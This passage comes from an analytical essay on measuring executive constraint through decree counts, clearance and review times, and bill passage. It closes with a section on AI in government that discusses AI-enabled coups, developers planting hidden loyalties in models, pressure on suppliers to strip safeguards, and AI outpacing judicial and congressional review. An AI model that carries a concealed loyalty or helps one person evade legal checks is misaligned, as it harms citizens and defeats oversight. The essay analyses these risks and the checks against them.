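The ratio is also misleading over short periods. In the first 100 days there were 143 orders and five laws, or almost 29 orders per law. That is more than twice Germany's ratio in 1932, although German decrees took the place of laws and many American orders had little effect. From then until October 2026 there were 149 orders and 116 laws, or about 1.3 orders per law. New Congresses pass few laws in their first months, so a ratio over a full two-year Congress is more useful.

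Laws vary in importance as much as orders do. DeSilver separates ceremonial laws, such as those that rename federal buildings, from substantial ones, and a good ratio of orders to laws would exclude ceremonial documents of both kinds. But one law can contain a huge amount of policy. The budget law of July 2025, which counts as a single law, doubled the money for immigration enforcement to $37.5 billion a year and did a great deal else.

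King (2025), in *Governing by Decree*, interprets the American case as a sign of strength. Republicans held both chambers of Congress and Trump was a forceful party leader, so King sees Trump's use of orders in place of laws as a deliberate strategy. He also points to sympathetic judges and to Republican legislators who feared that Trump would back primary challengers against them. He therefore thinks Neustadt's picture of a president who must persuade Congress is outdated.

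King's argument is persuasive up to a point, but although Trump's party controlled both chambers, Democrats had enough senators to block most bills. Trump did take the budget law to Congress, where a special procedure for taxes and spending could avoid that obstacle. On subjects where he would have needed Democratic votes, an order may have been the only way to get part of what he wanted, so some of the orders fit Neustadt's view better than King allows.

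A researcher can also check what the legislature did before each decree. If it had refused the executive's request, as Congress did over the border wall, the decree is an attempt to get around it. If the executive had the votes to pass a law but issued a decree anyway, it probably acted alone by choice. If the legislature had recently voted to hand over the power, as in Hungary, the decree rests on delegation. This takes far longer than counting decrees, and decrees based on old laws are hard to classify, because a power granted in 1977 is little evidence of what Congress wants now.

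The answer can also change over time. The House gave up its power to force a vote on the Canadian tariffs, which left them to the president, but it later took that power back and voted against him. The same policy therefore looked like delegation in 2025 and like evasion by February 2026.

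## Time to effect: from announcement to implementation

Time to effect is the number of days from a policy's announcement until it takes effect. It captures differences that a count of orders misses. For example, the emergency tariffs of 2025 could change overnight, while the Section 301 tariffs that eventually replaced them needed an investigation and about a month's notice. But veto players are only one cause of delay, and the decisions that meet the most resistance often never take effect, so the measure leaves them out.

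### Five stages

A government decision can pass through five stages, and the time it takes is their sum:

*T* = *D* + *C* + *L* + *R* + *X*

| Stage | What happens | Who can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *D*: drafting | An agency or the president's staff writes the text | Officials who know the subject can stall, or write something weaker |
| *C*: internal clearance | The White House budget office sends the draft to other agencies, and government lawyers check that it is legal | The budget director, the attorney general or another agency can object, though the president can overrule them |
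| *L*: legally required steps | Officials publish a proposal, take public comments or make a finding that a statute demands | Officials can decline to make the finding. Commenters have no veto |
| *R*: outside review | Courts hear challenges and Congress may vote | Judges, and legislators who have the votes |
| *X*: carrying out | Officials write rules, collect money, inspect or pay | Officials can drag their feet, or may be unable to do the work |

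The sum is exact only if each stage starts when the one before it ends. Lawyers often see a draft early, and courts often review a decision that is already in force, in which case *R* adds nothing to the time to effect unless a judge suspends the decision. The litigation over the emergency tariffs lasted about a year, and importers paid the tariffs throughout.

How much of *T* the public sees depends on when the government announces the policy. Suppose three governments each take 120 days to draft a new rule, 70 to clear it, 60 for public comment and 90 to carry it out, and nobody sues. The first announces the idea before drafting begins, so its time to effect is 340 days. The second waits until the proposal is ready for comment, which gives 150 days, and the third announces only the final text, which gives 90.

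### How long clearance takes

Presidents usually announce an executive order when they sign it, after drafting and clearance are over, so timing those stages requires archives. For the book *By Executive Order*, Andrew Rudalevige drew a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 orders issued from 1937 to 2004 and worked out how long each draft had been under consideration. *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that the median was 33 days and the mean 76.4, with a range from one day to 1,646, more than a full presidential term.

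A mean more than twice the median implies that a few orders took very long. Five orders that took 10, 20, 33, 60 and 259 days would have exactly this mean and median, and without the slowest the mean would fall to about 31. The median better describes a typical order. If resistance affects speed at all, it is more likely to appear among the slow orders.

About six in ten orders come mainly from departments and agencies rather than the president's own staff, so a quick clearance may mean only that an agency wanted the order and no other agency objected.

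Rudalevige (2020), in *Central Clearance as Presidential Management*, describes how draft orders are cleared. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, asks every agency with an interest for comments and tries to settle disagreements. The Justice Department then reviews the order's "form and legality". Franklin Roosevelt ruled in 1936 that if the budget director or the attorney general disapproved of a draft, it should reach the president only with a statement of their reasons. In *A Norm Restored?*, Bale, who used to work at OMB, writes that many drafts go through at least three versions. Bale adds that the office may also hold back a sensitive draft because the moment is wrong, so some long clearances are due to political timing.

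Objections delayed Bill Clinton's 1997 order on children's health by a few months. The order told agencies to give priority to environmental risks to children. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent a draft to OMB in January, and some 17 agencies and White House offices became involved. All of them favoured protecting children, but many disliked the means. By 1 April the EPA was complaining that it had already weakened the text. Clinton then asked for a further change to ease the burden on departments, and signed on 21 April. The objections also changed what the order required, which a measure of speed would not capture.

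Ronald Reagan's 1981 order on regulation went much faster, although agencies liked it far less. It required them to show that the benefits of a new rule outweighed its costs, and to submit their rules to OMB for review. Agencies had complained that this would cause long delays and centralise too much power. OMB sent the draft to departments at about 8 p.m. on Friday 13 February and asked for comments by 11 a.m. on Monday, a public holiday. On Tuesday the departments' lawyers came to the White House expecting to discuss revisions and found that Reagan had already signed the order. Its speed is evidence that the White House left agencies no time to resist, but a researcher who saw only the dates might conclude that nobody had objected.

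Bale writes that White House staff drafted Donald Trump's first travel ban and the Justice Department cleared it, but that it apparently never reached OMB. Courts stopped the ban soon afterwards, so the administration lost the time it had saved on internal clearance.

### Drafts that never appear

Rudalevige also found 237 draft orders in OMB's archives that no president issued. The most common reason was dissent within the bureaucracy, which accounted for 37.1% of them, or about 88 drafts.

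The average of 76.4 days excludes these drafts because they were never completed. Mayer, in *The Importance of Studying Things That Don't Happen*, calls this selection bias, because researchers who look only at published orders cannot see what happened between a proposal and the decision to drop it. The bias can even reverse the ranking of two governments.

Suppose two presidents each start with ten drafts, of which six meet no resistance and take 20 days each to issue. The first president pushes two of the other four through after 200 days each and gives up on the rest, so his eight orders take 65 days on average. The second president's officials block all four, so his six orders take 20 days on average. The second president looks more than three times as fast, even though he lost twice as many drafts.

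The share of drafts that officials block is often better evidence of constraint than delay. A draft may be slow only because the office handling it is busy, whereas one dropped because of dissent has met a real obstacle. Speed measures could include blocked drafts by using the survival methods applied to revocations and counting each draft as unfinished on the day its sponsor gave up. But this assumes that a blocked draft would otherwise have finished at the usual pace, which is hardly plausible for the drafts that met the most opposition.

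Rudalevige's figures do not establish what share of drafts were abandoned. Dividing 237 by the sum of 237 and 544 gives 30%, but the 237 are all the abandoned drafts he found, while the 544 are only a sample of the issued orders. Using all 5,850 issued orders instead gives about 4%. That is probably too low, because a draft had to leave a trace in the files to be found, and an official who expected a refusal may never have written one.

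Some unissued drafts are also poor evidence of constraint. In 1980 a White House aide to Jimmy Carter sent over a draft to be signed as soon as possible, and an OMB lawyer replied that it "doesn't look, smell, or read like an Executive order". Selin notes in *Reconsidering Agencies as Active Participants in Theories of Political Control* that an order can go unissued because a well-run administration weeded out a bad idea or because the president failed to bring officials along. Rudalevige's coding of reasons helps to separate these cases, which look the same from outside, but it depends on files that may stay closed for years, so nobody can calculate the share for a sitting president.

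### White House review of rules

Researchers have more recent data on the review that Reagan's order created. Agencies must send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of OMB, before they publish a proposal and again before they publish the final version. The standing limit is 90 days with one possible extension of 30. Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, a yearly survey of federal regulation, gives the number of reviews and their average length:

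| Year | Reviews | Average days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 831 | 31 |
| 2011 | 740 | 58 |
| 2012 | 424 | 79 |
| 2013 | 418 | 137 |
| 2021 | 503 | 59 |
| 2024 | 554 | 81 |
| 2025 | 449 | 78 |

The average review time more than doubled between 2011 and 2013 while the number of reviews fell by almost half, so a flood of new rules cannot explain the increase. Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013) reported that the Administrative Conference of the United States, an official advisory body, suggested that politics may have slowed the reviews before the 2012 election. If so, Barack Obama's own office was holding up his agencies' rules. Because OIRA works for the president, a long review is often a sign that the White House is constraining an agency, but it is weak evidence that anyone is constraining the White House.

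*Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) examined more than 22,000 reviewed rules and found that politics affected the length of reviews, but that reviews also took longer when OIRA was understaffed and overworked. Under those conditions, the office was less able to speed up the rules the president cared about most. Hiring more reviewers could therefore speed up a government without removing anyone's power to object.

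The averages also lag behind events, because OIRA records the length of a review only when it ends. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014) notes that the average may rise because the office is finishing old cases. That seems to have happened between June 2013 and March 2014, when the number of rules that had been waiting for more than a year fell from 38 to 21, pushing the average up. The average still excluded 14 unfinished reviews that had lasted more than two years.

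On 21 October 2025, a memorandum from the second Trump administration limited the review of most deregulatory actions to 28 days, according to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*. The limit is 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful, and the memorandum encouraged agencies to skip public comment on these repeals, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). That year, the health department also dropped a long-standing promise to take comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts.

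Reviews in 2025 averaged 78 days, only three fewer than in 2024, though the memorandum came too late in the year to affect the average much. The 98 reviews of economically significant rules averaged 40 days, the shortest for such rules since 2009, while the other 351 averaged 89, the longest since 2015. The White House seems to have moved its priorities to the front of the queue, but the 2025 figures don't show whether anyone lost a chance to object.

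Comparisons with Joe Biden's first year conflict. The consultancy Capstone's *The Courts, the Calendar, and the Cost of Trump’s Regulatory Ambition* found that reviews were slightly shorter on average under Trump, while Crews's figures show reviews in 2025 taking well over the 59 days they took in 2021. The two sources may cover different months, since a calendar year includes the outgoing president's last few weeks.

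The administration has also made the process longer for some agencies. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent regulators to submit their rules to OIRA for the first time. Rules from one of them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, spend an average of 70 days there, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Public comment takes another 30 days on average, and after answering the comments the commission must send the rule back for a second review. If that takes as long as the first, the steps add up to 170 days, not counting drafting or the replies to comments. One final rule, on credit ratings, had been at OIRA for 358 days. A president who gains control over an agency can thus lengthen its time to effect, contrary to the simple reading of the measure.

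Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) calculated that OIRA's review took 3% to 9% of the time needed to make an economically significant rule, averaging 5.8%. Halving the length of reviews would therefore shorten the whole process by about 3%. Approved rules also wait to be published, a delay that a Cato Institute article measured for 491 rules from cabinet agencies. Researchers who want to know why rules take so long have to look mainly at the drafting, the evidence and the comments, which OIRA's public data don't cover.

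### Whether agencies carry orders out

An executive order can be signed and then have no effect. Rudalevige ended his book by saying that "we don't know" whether agencies carry out orders as presidents expect. Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025) studied this question in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, using 103 orders from 1988 to 2004. Because most agency activity is hard to observe, they checked whether the agency had issued a final rule in response to each order.

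Agencies were more likely to respond when the order was specific and when they had the capacity to comply. Agencies with more influence were better able to avoid responding. Whether the White House drafted the order centrally or involved the agency made little difference on its own, but agencies whose structure protects them from presidential control responded less than others to orders drafted without their involvement.

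This suggests that leaving an agency out can shorten clearance but lead the agency not to act on the order later. A measure of speed that ends at signature would capture only the time saved. The test suits orders that call for a rule, but is of little use for those that call for a report, a reorganisation or a change in enforcement. It would also count a final rule as a response even if the rule did less than the president wanted.

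### Bills in parliament

Parliaments publish the dates on which bills are introduced and passed, so it is easier to test with bills whether more veto players mean more delay. In *Veto Players and Welfare State Change*, Däubler studied 341 bills on pensions, family benefits and other social entitlements in Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom between 1987 and 2003. Cabinets introduced 146 of them, of which 96% became law. Members or groups of the governing parties introduced the other 195, of which 25% became law.

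The study used survival analysis to estimate effects on the time to a bill's adoption, separately for the two types of bill. The model predicts the logarithm of that time, so a coefficient of 0.89 multiplies the time by exp(0.89), or about 2.4.

| | Governing parties' bills | Cabinet bills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more party in government | 0.89 (2.4 times as long) | 0.03 (no clear effect) |
| One more point of distance between the parties, on a 20-point scale | 0.17 (1.2 times as long) | −0.02 (no clear effect) |
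| Opposition controls a second chamber that must approve the bill | 2.41 (11 times as long) | 0.00 (no effect) |

Däubler interprets only the direction of these effects, because the model also lets the pattern of adoption over time differ between the two types of bill. The multiples in brackets deserve even more caution, because three-quarters of the governing parties' bills never passed. The estimates therefore mix slow bills with failed ones, and a bill that takes 11 times as long will in practice never pass.

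Having more parties, or parties further apart, lengthens the process for bills introduced from the floor but has no visible effect on cabinet bills. This is most likely because coalition partners settle their disagreements before a cabinet bill reaches parliament. Cabinets may also introduce only bills the second chamber will accept, hand awkward ones to friendly members, or bypass parliament altogether. In Belgium, a cabinet could ask for a "task law" that let it decide matters normally reserved for parliament, and these bills passed in less than half the usual time. German governments adjust the pace of their bills to the majority they expect in the second chamber, which is another reason not to treat fast passage as a sign of weak opposition.

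Earlier studies are fairly consistent with this. Däubler reports that Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg found that German and Dutch bills took longer to pass and were amended more when the coalition partners disagreed on them, while the opposition made hardly any difference. Rolf Becker and Thomas Saalfeld found no delay from veto players when they treated a bill's passage as a single episode, but they assumed that government and private bills follow the same pattern. Däubler's results suggest that this assumption could hide a delay.

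Veto players may still delay cabinet bills during the months of negotiation before the first date in the parliamentary record, but there are no comparable data on those months.

### When the clock starts and stops

Clinton's children's health order began with an Environmental Protection Agency memo in August 1996 and took about eight months from then. It took between three and four months from the draft's arrival at the Office of Management and Budget, and no time from the public announcement.

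The end point of the measurement is as open to choice as the starting point. On 1 February 2025, President Trump ordered an end to duty-free entry for small parcels from China as part of his first emergency tariffs.

| The clock stops at | Date | Days since the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | 1 February 2025 | 0 |
| Legal force | 4 February | 3 |
| Lasting effect on parcels | 2 May | 90 |

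A database that compares signing dates with official start dates would record a delay of three days for the measure and rank it among the fastest decisions of the year. For importers, it took three months to take effect, because Trump suspended it on 5 February. Only this longer delay reflects the lack of capacity behind the suspension.

The endpoint chosen for measuring speed also determines whose power to block a policy is counted. *Reviewing Presidential Orders* explains that opponents of a presidential directive usually wait until an agency acts on it and then sue over the agency's action. When Obama told the Labor Department to update the rules on overtime pay, nobody challenged the instruction itself, and the lawsuits came after the department had issued its final rule. Measuring only the time to signature therefore leaves out the courts in such cases. Measuring the time until a rule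 takes legal effect may leave them out too, because judges sometimes suspend a rule only after that date.

The best way to measure constraint by speed is to count the time from the first public announcement to the first effect that someone outside the government can observe. This takes more work, because a researcher has to decide what counts as an effect for each decision, and two careful people may disagree. It also works badly for governments that don't announce their plans until everything is ready, so researchers need archives to measure how long those governments took.

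Time to effect looks too short if the researcher drops announcements that come to nothing. Suppose a government announces ten measures. Four take effect after ten days, and six have still done nothing after 100. The average for the finished ones is ten days, which suggests an executive that meets no resistance. If the other six stay in the data as unfinished, the median is more than 100 days.

The same goes for announcements about speed. Three days after the memorandum that promised 28-day reviews, OIRA received a proposed rule on who qualifies automatically for food stamps. The memorandum may not have applied to this rule, but on 19 July 2026 OIRA's public list still showed it as pending, 268 days after it arrived. The ordinary limit is 120 days.

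## How AI shortens government action and which checks it could remove

Much of the time between a government decision and its effect goes to written work, such as searching old rules, drafting new ones, answering comments and checking applications. Since 2025 several governments have given some of this work to AI, mostly to large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The table lists the savings they claim. Every figure comes from the government body that uses or promotes the system.

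| Government body | Task given to AI | Claimed saving | Who claims it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Transportation Department | Drafting proposed rules | A first draft in 20 minutes, and 30 days from idea to a text ready for White House review | Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel |
| Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit | Choosing rules to repeal and drafting the repeals | 93% of the labour | DOGE |
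| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Finding precedents and comparing documents in licence reviews | Months off each review | Basia Sall, its chief data officer |
| US Energy Department | Turning a reactor's safety analysis into licence documents | About a day for a chapter that takes four to six weeks by hand | The department |
| United Arab Emirates | Drafting and amending laws | Up to 70% of the time | The cabinet |

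### What the claims rest on

The Transportation Department writes the safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. In January 2026, ProPublica reported from records and interviews with six employees that the department planned to draft those rules with Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that the model could do 80% to 90% of the work. He asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule but apparently lacked the text of the regulation itself.

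Models have improved a lot since then, so that omission is weak evidence of what AI can draft now. Zerzan's remarks to colleagues are better evidence of what the department wanted from it. He told them they didn't need a very good rule, only one that was "good enough", and said "we're flooding the zone". His 20 minutes and 30 days were targets for drafting alone, so White House review and public comment would still take as long as before. One employee said the department had already drafted an aviation rule with AI but had not published it. Two of the administration's own technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading the way, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

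DOGE wanted an AI tool to examine about 200,000 federal regulations and mark half of them for removal by January 2026. beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* reproduces the Washington Post's account of a leaked presentation, in which DOGE claimed that the tool had completed decisions on 1,083 sections of housing rules in under two weeks. A supportive article, the Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations*, puts reviewing 100,000 regulations by hand at 3.6 million hours, or 36 hours each. A 93% saving would leave about two and a half hours each. Reviewing the housing rules in two weeks would have taken about 490 people at 36 hours a section, or 34 people at two and a half hours. A section may be shorter than a whole regulation, so both staffing estimates are rough.

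Three employees of the housing department confirmed that an AI tool had reviewed hundreds of lines of its rules, perhaps more than 1,000, and suggested edits or deletions. Their account supports the claim that the department used AI, but not the claimed hours. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the project, wrote that the department had not said whether it deployed SweetREX, a tool that a DOGE associate had pitched to it. Even after an agency decides that a rule should go, it usually has to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court will accept.

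Other American agencies use AI for narrower tasks. The Treasury has a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts documents, and several agencies are building tools to sort public comments, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

The NRC, which licenses reactors, publishes better data on its own speed. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* compares how long it planned to spend on six safety reviews with how long they took:

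| Project | Planned months | Actual months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kairos Hermes 1 reactor | 21 | 18 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 reactor | 14 | 10 |
| Abilene Christian University reactor | 22 | 21 |
| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant | 14 | 10 |
| NuScale reactor design | 24 | 22 |
| TerraPower Kemmerer reactor | 27 | 18 |

Together the reviews took 99 months instead of 122, a saving of 19%. AI can explain little of this saving because the Kairos, Abilene Christian and NuScale reviews ended between late 2023 and May 2025, before the commission had any generative AI tools. Its first, a chatbot that answers questions from the commission's documents, arrived in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). TerraPower's review, which finished furthest ahead of schedule, ended in December 2025, so it overlapped with the chatbot for only a few months.

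Other changes could also have shortened the reviews. Staff reused environmental work from the first Kairos review in the second. An executive order of May 2025 set deadlines of 12 and 18 months for reviews. A year later, when the NRC (2026) published an account of its achievements, the commission's chairman called the order "the catalyst". The account did not mention AI. Five weeks after that, Sall said that AI was shortening reviews, according to *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). In March Sall had told FedScoop that most of the agency's uses of AI were still pilots. The pilots may have spread quickly that spring, but the deadlines, the new procedures and the AI all arrived at about the same time, so any of them could have saved months.

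*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) projected that AI could cut the time for a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review by 65% and the labour by up to 77%. In a demonstration, Energy Department laboratories worked with Microsoft and a company called Everstar to convert a safety analysis into the documents that the NRC requires, according to the department. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* reports that the AI produced a 208-page chapter in about a day, but needed work on distinguishing a reactor's safety limits from its ordinary operating range.

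That demonstration would help applicants but would not necessarily speed up the NRC's review. If companies can write applications in days, the NRC's queue may grow. The commission already expects many more applications, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) shows that 357 staff left in the first nine months of the fiscal year and 72 joined.

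In April 2025, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. It planned to connect federal and local laws with court judgments and data on public services, and to use AI to draft legislation and regularly suggest amendments. Before the system was running, the cabinet forecast that it would speed up lawmaking by 70%. That gain would come mostly from greater capacity, because the government already faced few vetoes. The Federal National Council, the country's nearest equivalent to a parliament, can discuss bills and recommend changes but cannot block them.

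### Fewer people who can refuse

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that practical obstacles, such as career officials who work slowly, misread instructions or quietly resist, have limited presidents more than the Constitution has. He quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, would sit in the White House and say "Do this! Do that!" and find that nothing happened.

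An AI system would lack several of the reasons officials have to resist orders. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda for lawyers, point out that the law protects officials who refuse to break it, that a later president's prosecutors may charge those who break it, and that people bring their own moral and political commitments to work. Unless the law requires otherwise, they expect the government to buy systems that do what the president and senior appointees want.

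Suppose a department wants to relax brake inspections on freight trains, against the advice of engineers who expect derailments. Without AI, the department needs the engineers, because nobody else can write the technical case. The engineers can ask for more tests, draft a weaker case, or put a memo in the file that a court will later read. With AI, the department's lawyers can produce a technical case by the afternoon and find one willing official to check it. Managers can then move the engineers to other work, or leave their jobs empty when they retire. The engineers lose their chance to object, though nobody has overruled them. This loss would matter, because dissent of this kind was the most common reason for abandoning a draft executive order in the archives that Rudalevige searched.

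The Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, net of hiring, since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. The losses came from a general campaign to shrink the workforce, not from AI, but AI makes it easier for the department to operate with fewer staff. One employee took the December demonstration to mean that staff would "proofread this machine product". Proofreaders who lack the expertise to write the document may not catch many of its errors. Newhouse (2025) covered an event where experts worried that officials would rely on an AI's answer because it seemed confident, and that government was losing the people best able to use the tools.

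Fewer staff also means fewer people who could report wrongdoing. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a military system that analyses video, can do what once took 2,000. Suppose the work involved something unlawful, and each person had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them did so would be about 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with 20. The real chance would depend on who the 20 were, and it would be smaller still if a commander chose them for loyalty.

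O'Keefe and colleagues make the same point about leaks. They list scandals that became public because insiders spoke up, from the My Lai massacre to the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison, and expect AI systems to keep secrets by design. Reporting on AI in American rulemaking supports their point, because it also relied on insiders. Six Transportation Department employees talked to ProPublica, and four government officials talked to the Washington Post about DOGE's plans. There is good evidence, then, that staff act as a check. The claim that AI will replace them on a large scale is so far supported only by argument, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI has yet to transform the executive branch.

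They also barely cover the companies that supply the AI, which could take the officials' place as objectors. These companies limit what their models will do, and the agenda, as it appears on Lawfare, a site on law and national security, mentions government attempts to coerce them into removing safeguards. A supplier that refuses is blocking policy, although no constitution gives it a veto. But a government can avoid such suppliers by using an open model, which anyone can download and run. Rozenshtein notes that DOGE used Meta's Llama and that Meta had no way to stop it.

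Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the same reasoning to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who have sometimes refused. If AI can do the work of both, a head of state could install systems loyal to one person and need almost nobody else. They also warn of two dangers that have no counterpart in an ordinary civil service. Developers could give a model a loyalty hidden from its users, and a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. They want governments and AI companies to agree on rules against both, and to build official systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup.

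Their argument draws on the history of coups and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It concerns the seizure of power, which is much more serious than drafting a transport rule quickly, and most governments that automate paperwork have no such aim. But both cases involve the number of people whose help a leader needs. If a government reduces that number for the sake of efficiency, its successors will also need fewer people's help.

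### One leader's preferences in thousands of decisions

By Rozenshtein's estimate, even the most diligent president can follow 20 or 30 issues and must leave the rest to nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies. He thinks AI could remove that limit, in a sequence that needs no new technology:

1. The White House trains a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, so that it predicts what the president would want.
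2. Agencies run their memos, agendas and recommendations through the model, and staff revise whatever it marks as out of line.
3. The model supplies a position on matters that the president has never considered, such as wetland permits, organic food labels or rural broadband.
4. Now and then the president looks at a few of the results and corrects them, which keeps the model up to date.

None of these steps requires an executive order. The people who lose influence are the officials who now decide such questions themselves, and they are not veto players in Tsebelis's sense. Kennedy and Rudalevige found that agencies with more influence were better able to avoid acting on executive orders. A model that screened every document would leave agencies much less room to avoid them.

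The last step, the president's spot check, is a weak safeguard. Suppose the model shapes 100,000 decisions and the president checks 50 at random and approves them all. At the usual 95% confidence level, he could still have rejected as many as 6% of the full set, or about 6,000 decisions, had he seen them. In that case, he would be responsible for policies he would have opposed, and whoever trained and maintained the model would have had more influence over them than he did.

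Rozenshtein's evidence that governments would do this is modest. In January 2025 the administration sent federal employees an email headed "Fork in the Road", which offered them a way to resign. DOGE used Llama to classify the replies. It later asked staff to list what they had done each week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Sorting emails is a much more limited use of AI than applying a president's views to wetland permits, and Rozenshtein describes the full system as one that does not exist but that a president could build.

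Whether such a system would remove a useful safeguard depends on what officials' independence is for. The *unitary executive* theory, which the Supreme Court has increasingly adopted, holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, the only official besides the vice president whom the whole country elects. On this view, a model that made every agency follow the president's wishes would bring government closer to what voters chose. Rozenshtein agrees that the theory implies this, but sees it as a reason to doubt the theory. He thinks that expert dissent and professional independence may be "what stands between us and tyranny", although he is less sure of his proposed solutions than of the problem.

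Presidents can also tighten control in older ways. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* quotes one person with knowledge of the White House's review of NRC rules, who said the aim was "no daylight" between the White House and the NRC. People did that review, but AI would make it practical for matters far too small for a White House lawyer to read.

### Action that outruns review

Before a court can stop an unlawful policy, someone it harms has to learn of it, find a lawyer and sue. A judge then has to suspend the policy before the harm is complete. This takes at least days. An agency that used AI to prepare 10,000 benefit terminations overnight and sent them all in the morning would be finished before anyone could sue. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that people would then have to seek compensation, which is harder to win from the federal government and may not repair the damage.

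President Trump imposed the emergency tariffs faster than the courts could rule on them, and he did so without AI. Customs officials knew what each importer had paid and could refund it, but a court cannot undo a deportation in the same way.

The volume of government action can defeat review, just as its speed can. Rozenshtein gives the example of a president who orders a single AI system to find everyone who has overstayed a visa and start proceedings against them all. Courts generally let officials choose which cases to pursue because no agency can pursue every one. Congress also set severe penalties assuming that prosecutors would go after serious offenders. If AI made it possible to pursue everybody, the law would become much harsher without any legislator voting for the change. Rozenshtein points out that it might also become more even-handed, because identical offences would get identical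 treatment.

Military action is the hardest case for outside review. Rozenshtein imagines an American AI system that detects an intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m., counterattacks under instructions officials approved in advance, and finishes within about three minutes. The president learns of it at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn later from television. Ashley Deeks of the University of Virginia calls the wider problem a "double black box", because secrecy surrounds a system whose reasoning even its designers cannot fully explain. In such a case, Congress would learn of the action too late to prevent it and would have difficulty investigating it.

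This part of the argument has the least direct evidence. Cyber defences already act automatically, and Zerzan's talk of flooding the zone shows that at least one senior official wanted quantity. But the examples above are hypothetical, and they depend on courts and legislatures keeping their present habits. A judge who expected overnight action could order an agency to give notice before it acted. However, the agenda on Lawfare gives a reason for pessimism. It lists preliminary injunctions against government policies, which have become harder to win, among the checks that have weakened without AI.

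### The case for faster government

Most people who wait for a government are waiting because their file is in a queue or an official is looking up how a similar case was handled, not because someone has yet to consent. White House reviews of rules took longer when the reviewing office was short of staff, as Bolton and colleagues found, and nobody designed that shortage as a safeguard. If AI lets an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission find a precedent in a minute instead of a day, the engineer can still reject the application. The commission's proposed general environmental statement for new reactors would shorten reviews in much the same way without AI. By settling common questions once, it would save up to 6,000 staff hours per application, or 40% of the total.

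Slow government also harms people, though less visibly than a bad rule does. Patients wait for treatments to be approved, and towns keep buying coal power while a reactor awaits its permit. Despite his warnings, Rozenshtein calls himself "the farthest thing from an AI skeptic" and expects faster service, better compliance and less bias. O'Keefe and colleagues see benefits in a president being able to carry out the programme that voters chose. A National Academy of Public Administration panel says that software that labels the parts of a rule by meaning could help agencies notice duplicate rules and help the public find passages worth commenting on, which would strengthen a check on the executive.

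AI might also speed up refusals. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, has begun to reward contractors that use AI to reject requests for treatment they consider wasteful. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that the same technology could just as well minimise the time it takes to approve necessary care.

The people who check the executive can use AI too. Schneier and Sanders describe a Colombian judge who used it in a ruling in 2023, and an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, who consults it on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. France built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments. By the end of 2024, about 20% of legislative staff in American states said they used AI, and another 40% were considering it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest building government AI systems that report to congressional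 committees automatically or comply with subpoenas and court orders by design, as well as legal tools that help citizens bring their own cases.

These examples mostly concern reading and drafting, and a shortage of drafts seldom stops Congress from checking a president. The House gave up its power to force a vote on the Canadian tariffs because its majority preferred not to vote, and AI would not have changed that preference. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the executive has more tasks to automate and one person in charge, while members of Congress have to agree among themselves. Courts are better placed to benefit from AI, since judges do want to get through their cases.

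Agencies may also waste the extra capacity AI gives them. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that agencies whose incentives stay the same will use AI to write better-looking justifications for decisions they would have made anyway. Law professor Nick Caputo, whose optimism Broughel was answering, agrees that agencies need the right incentives.

Some delay protects people, and the dispute over nuclear licensing is about how much. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI makes mistakes too often for a process meant to show that risks are under control. Senators pressed the NRC about the dangers of its fast-tracked reviews at a budget hearing in May 2026, according to FedScoop (2026). A ban would be too broad, since it would cover searching for precedents as well as judging whether a reactor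 is safe. The stronger worry is that a commission with a deadline, a growing queue and 285 fewer staff will be tempted to let its use of AI spread from searches to safety judgements.

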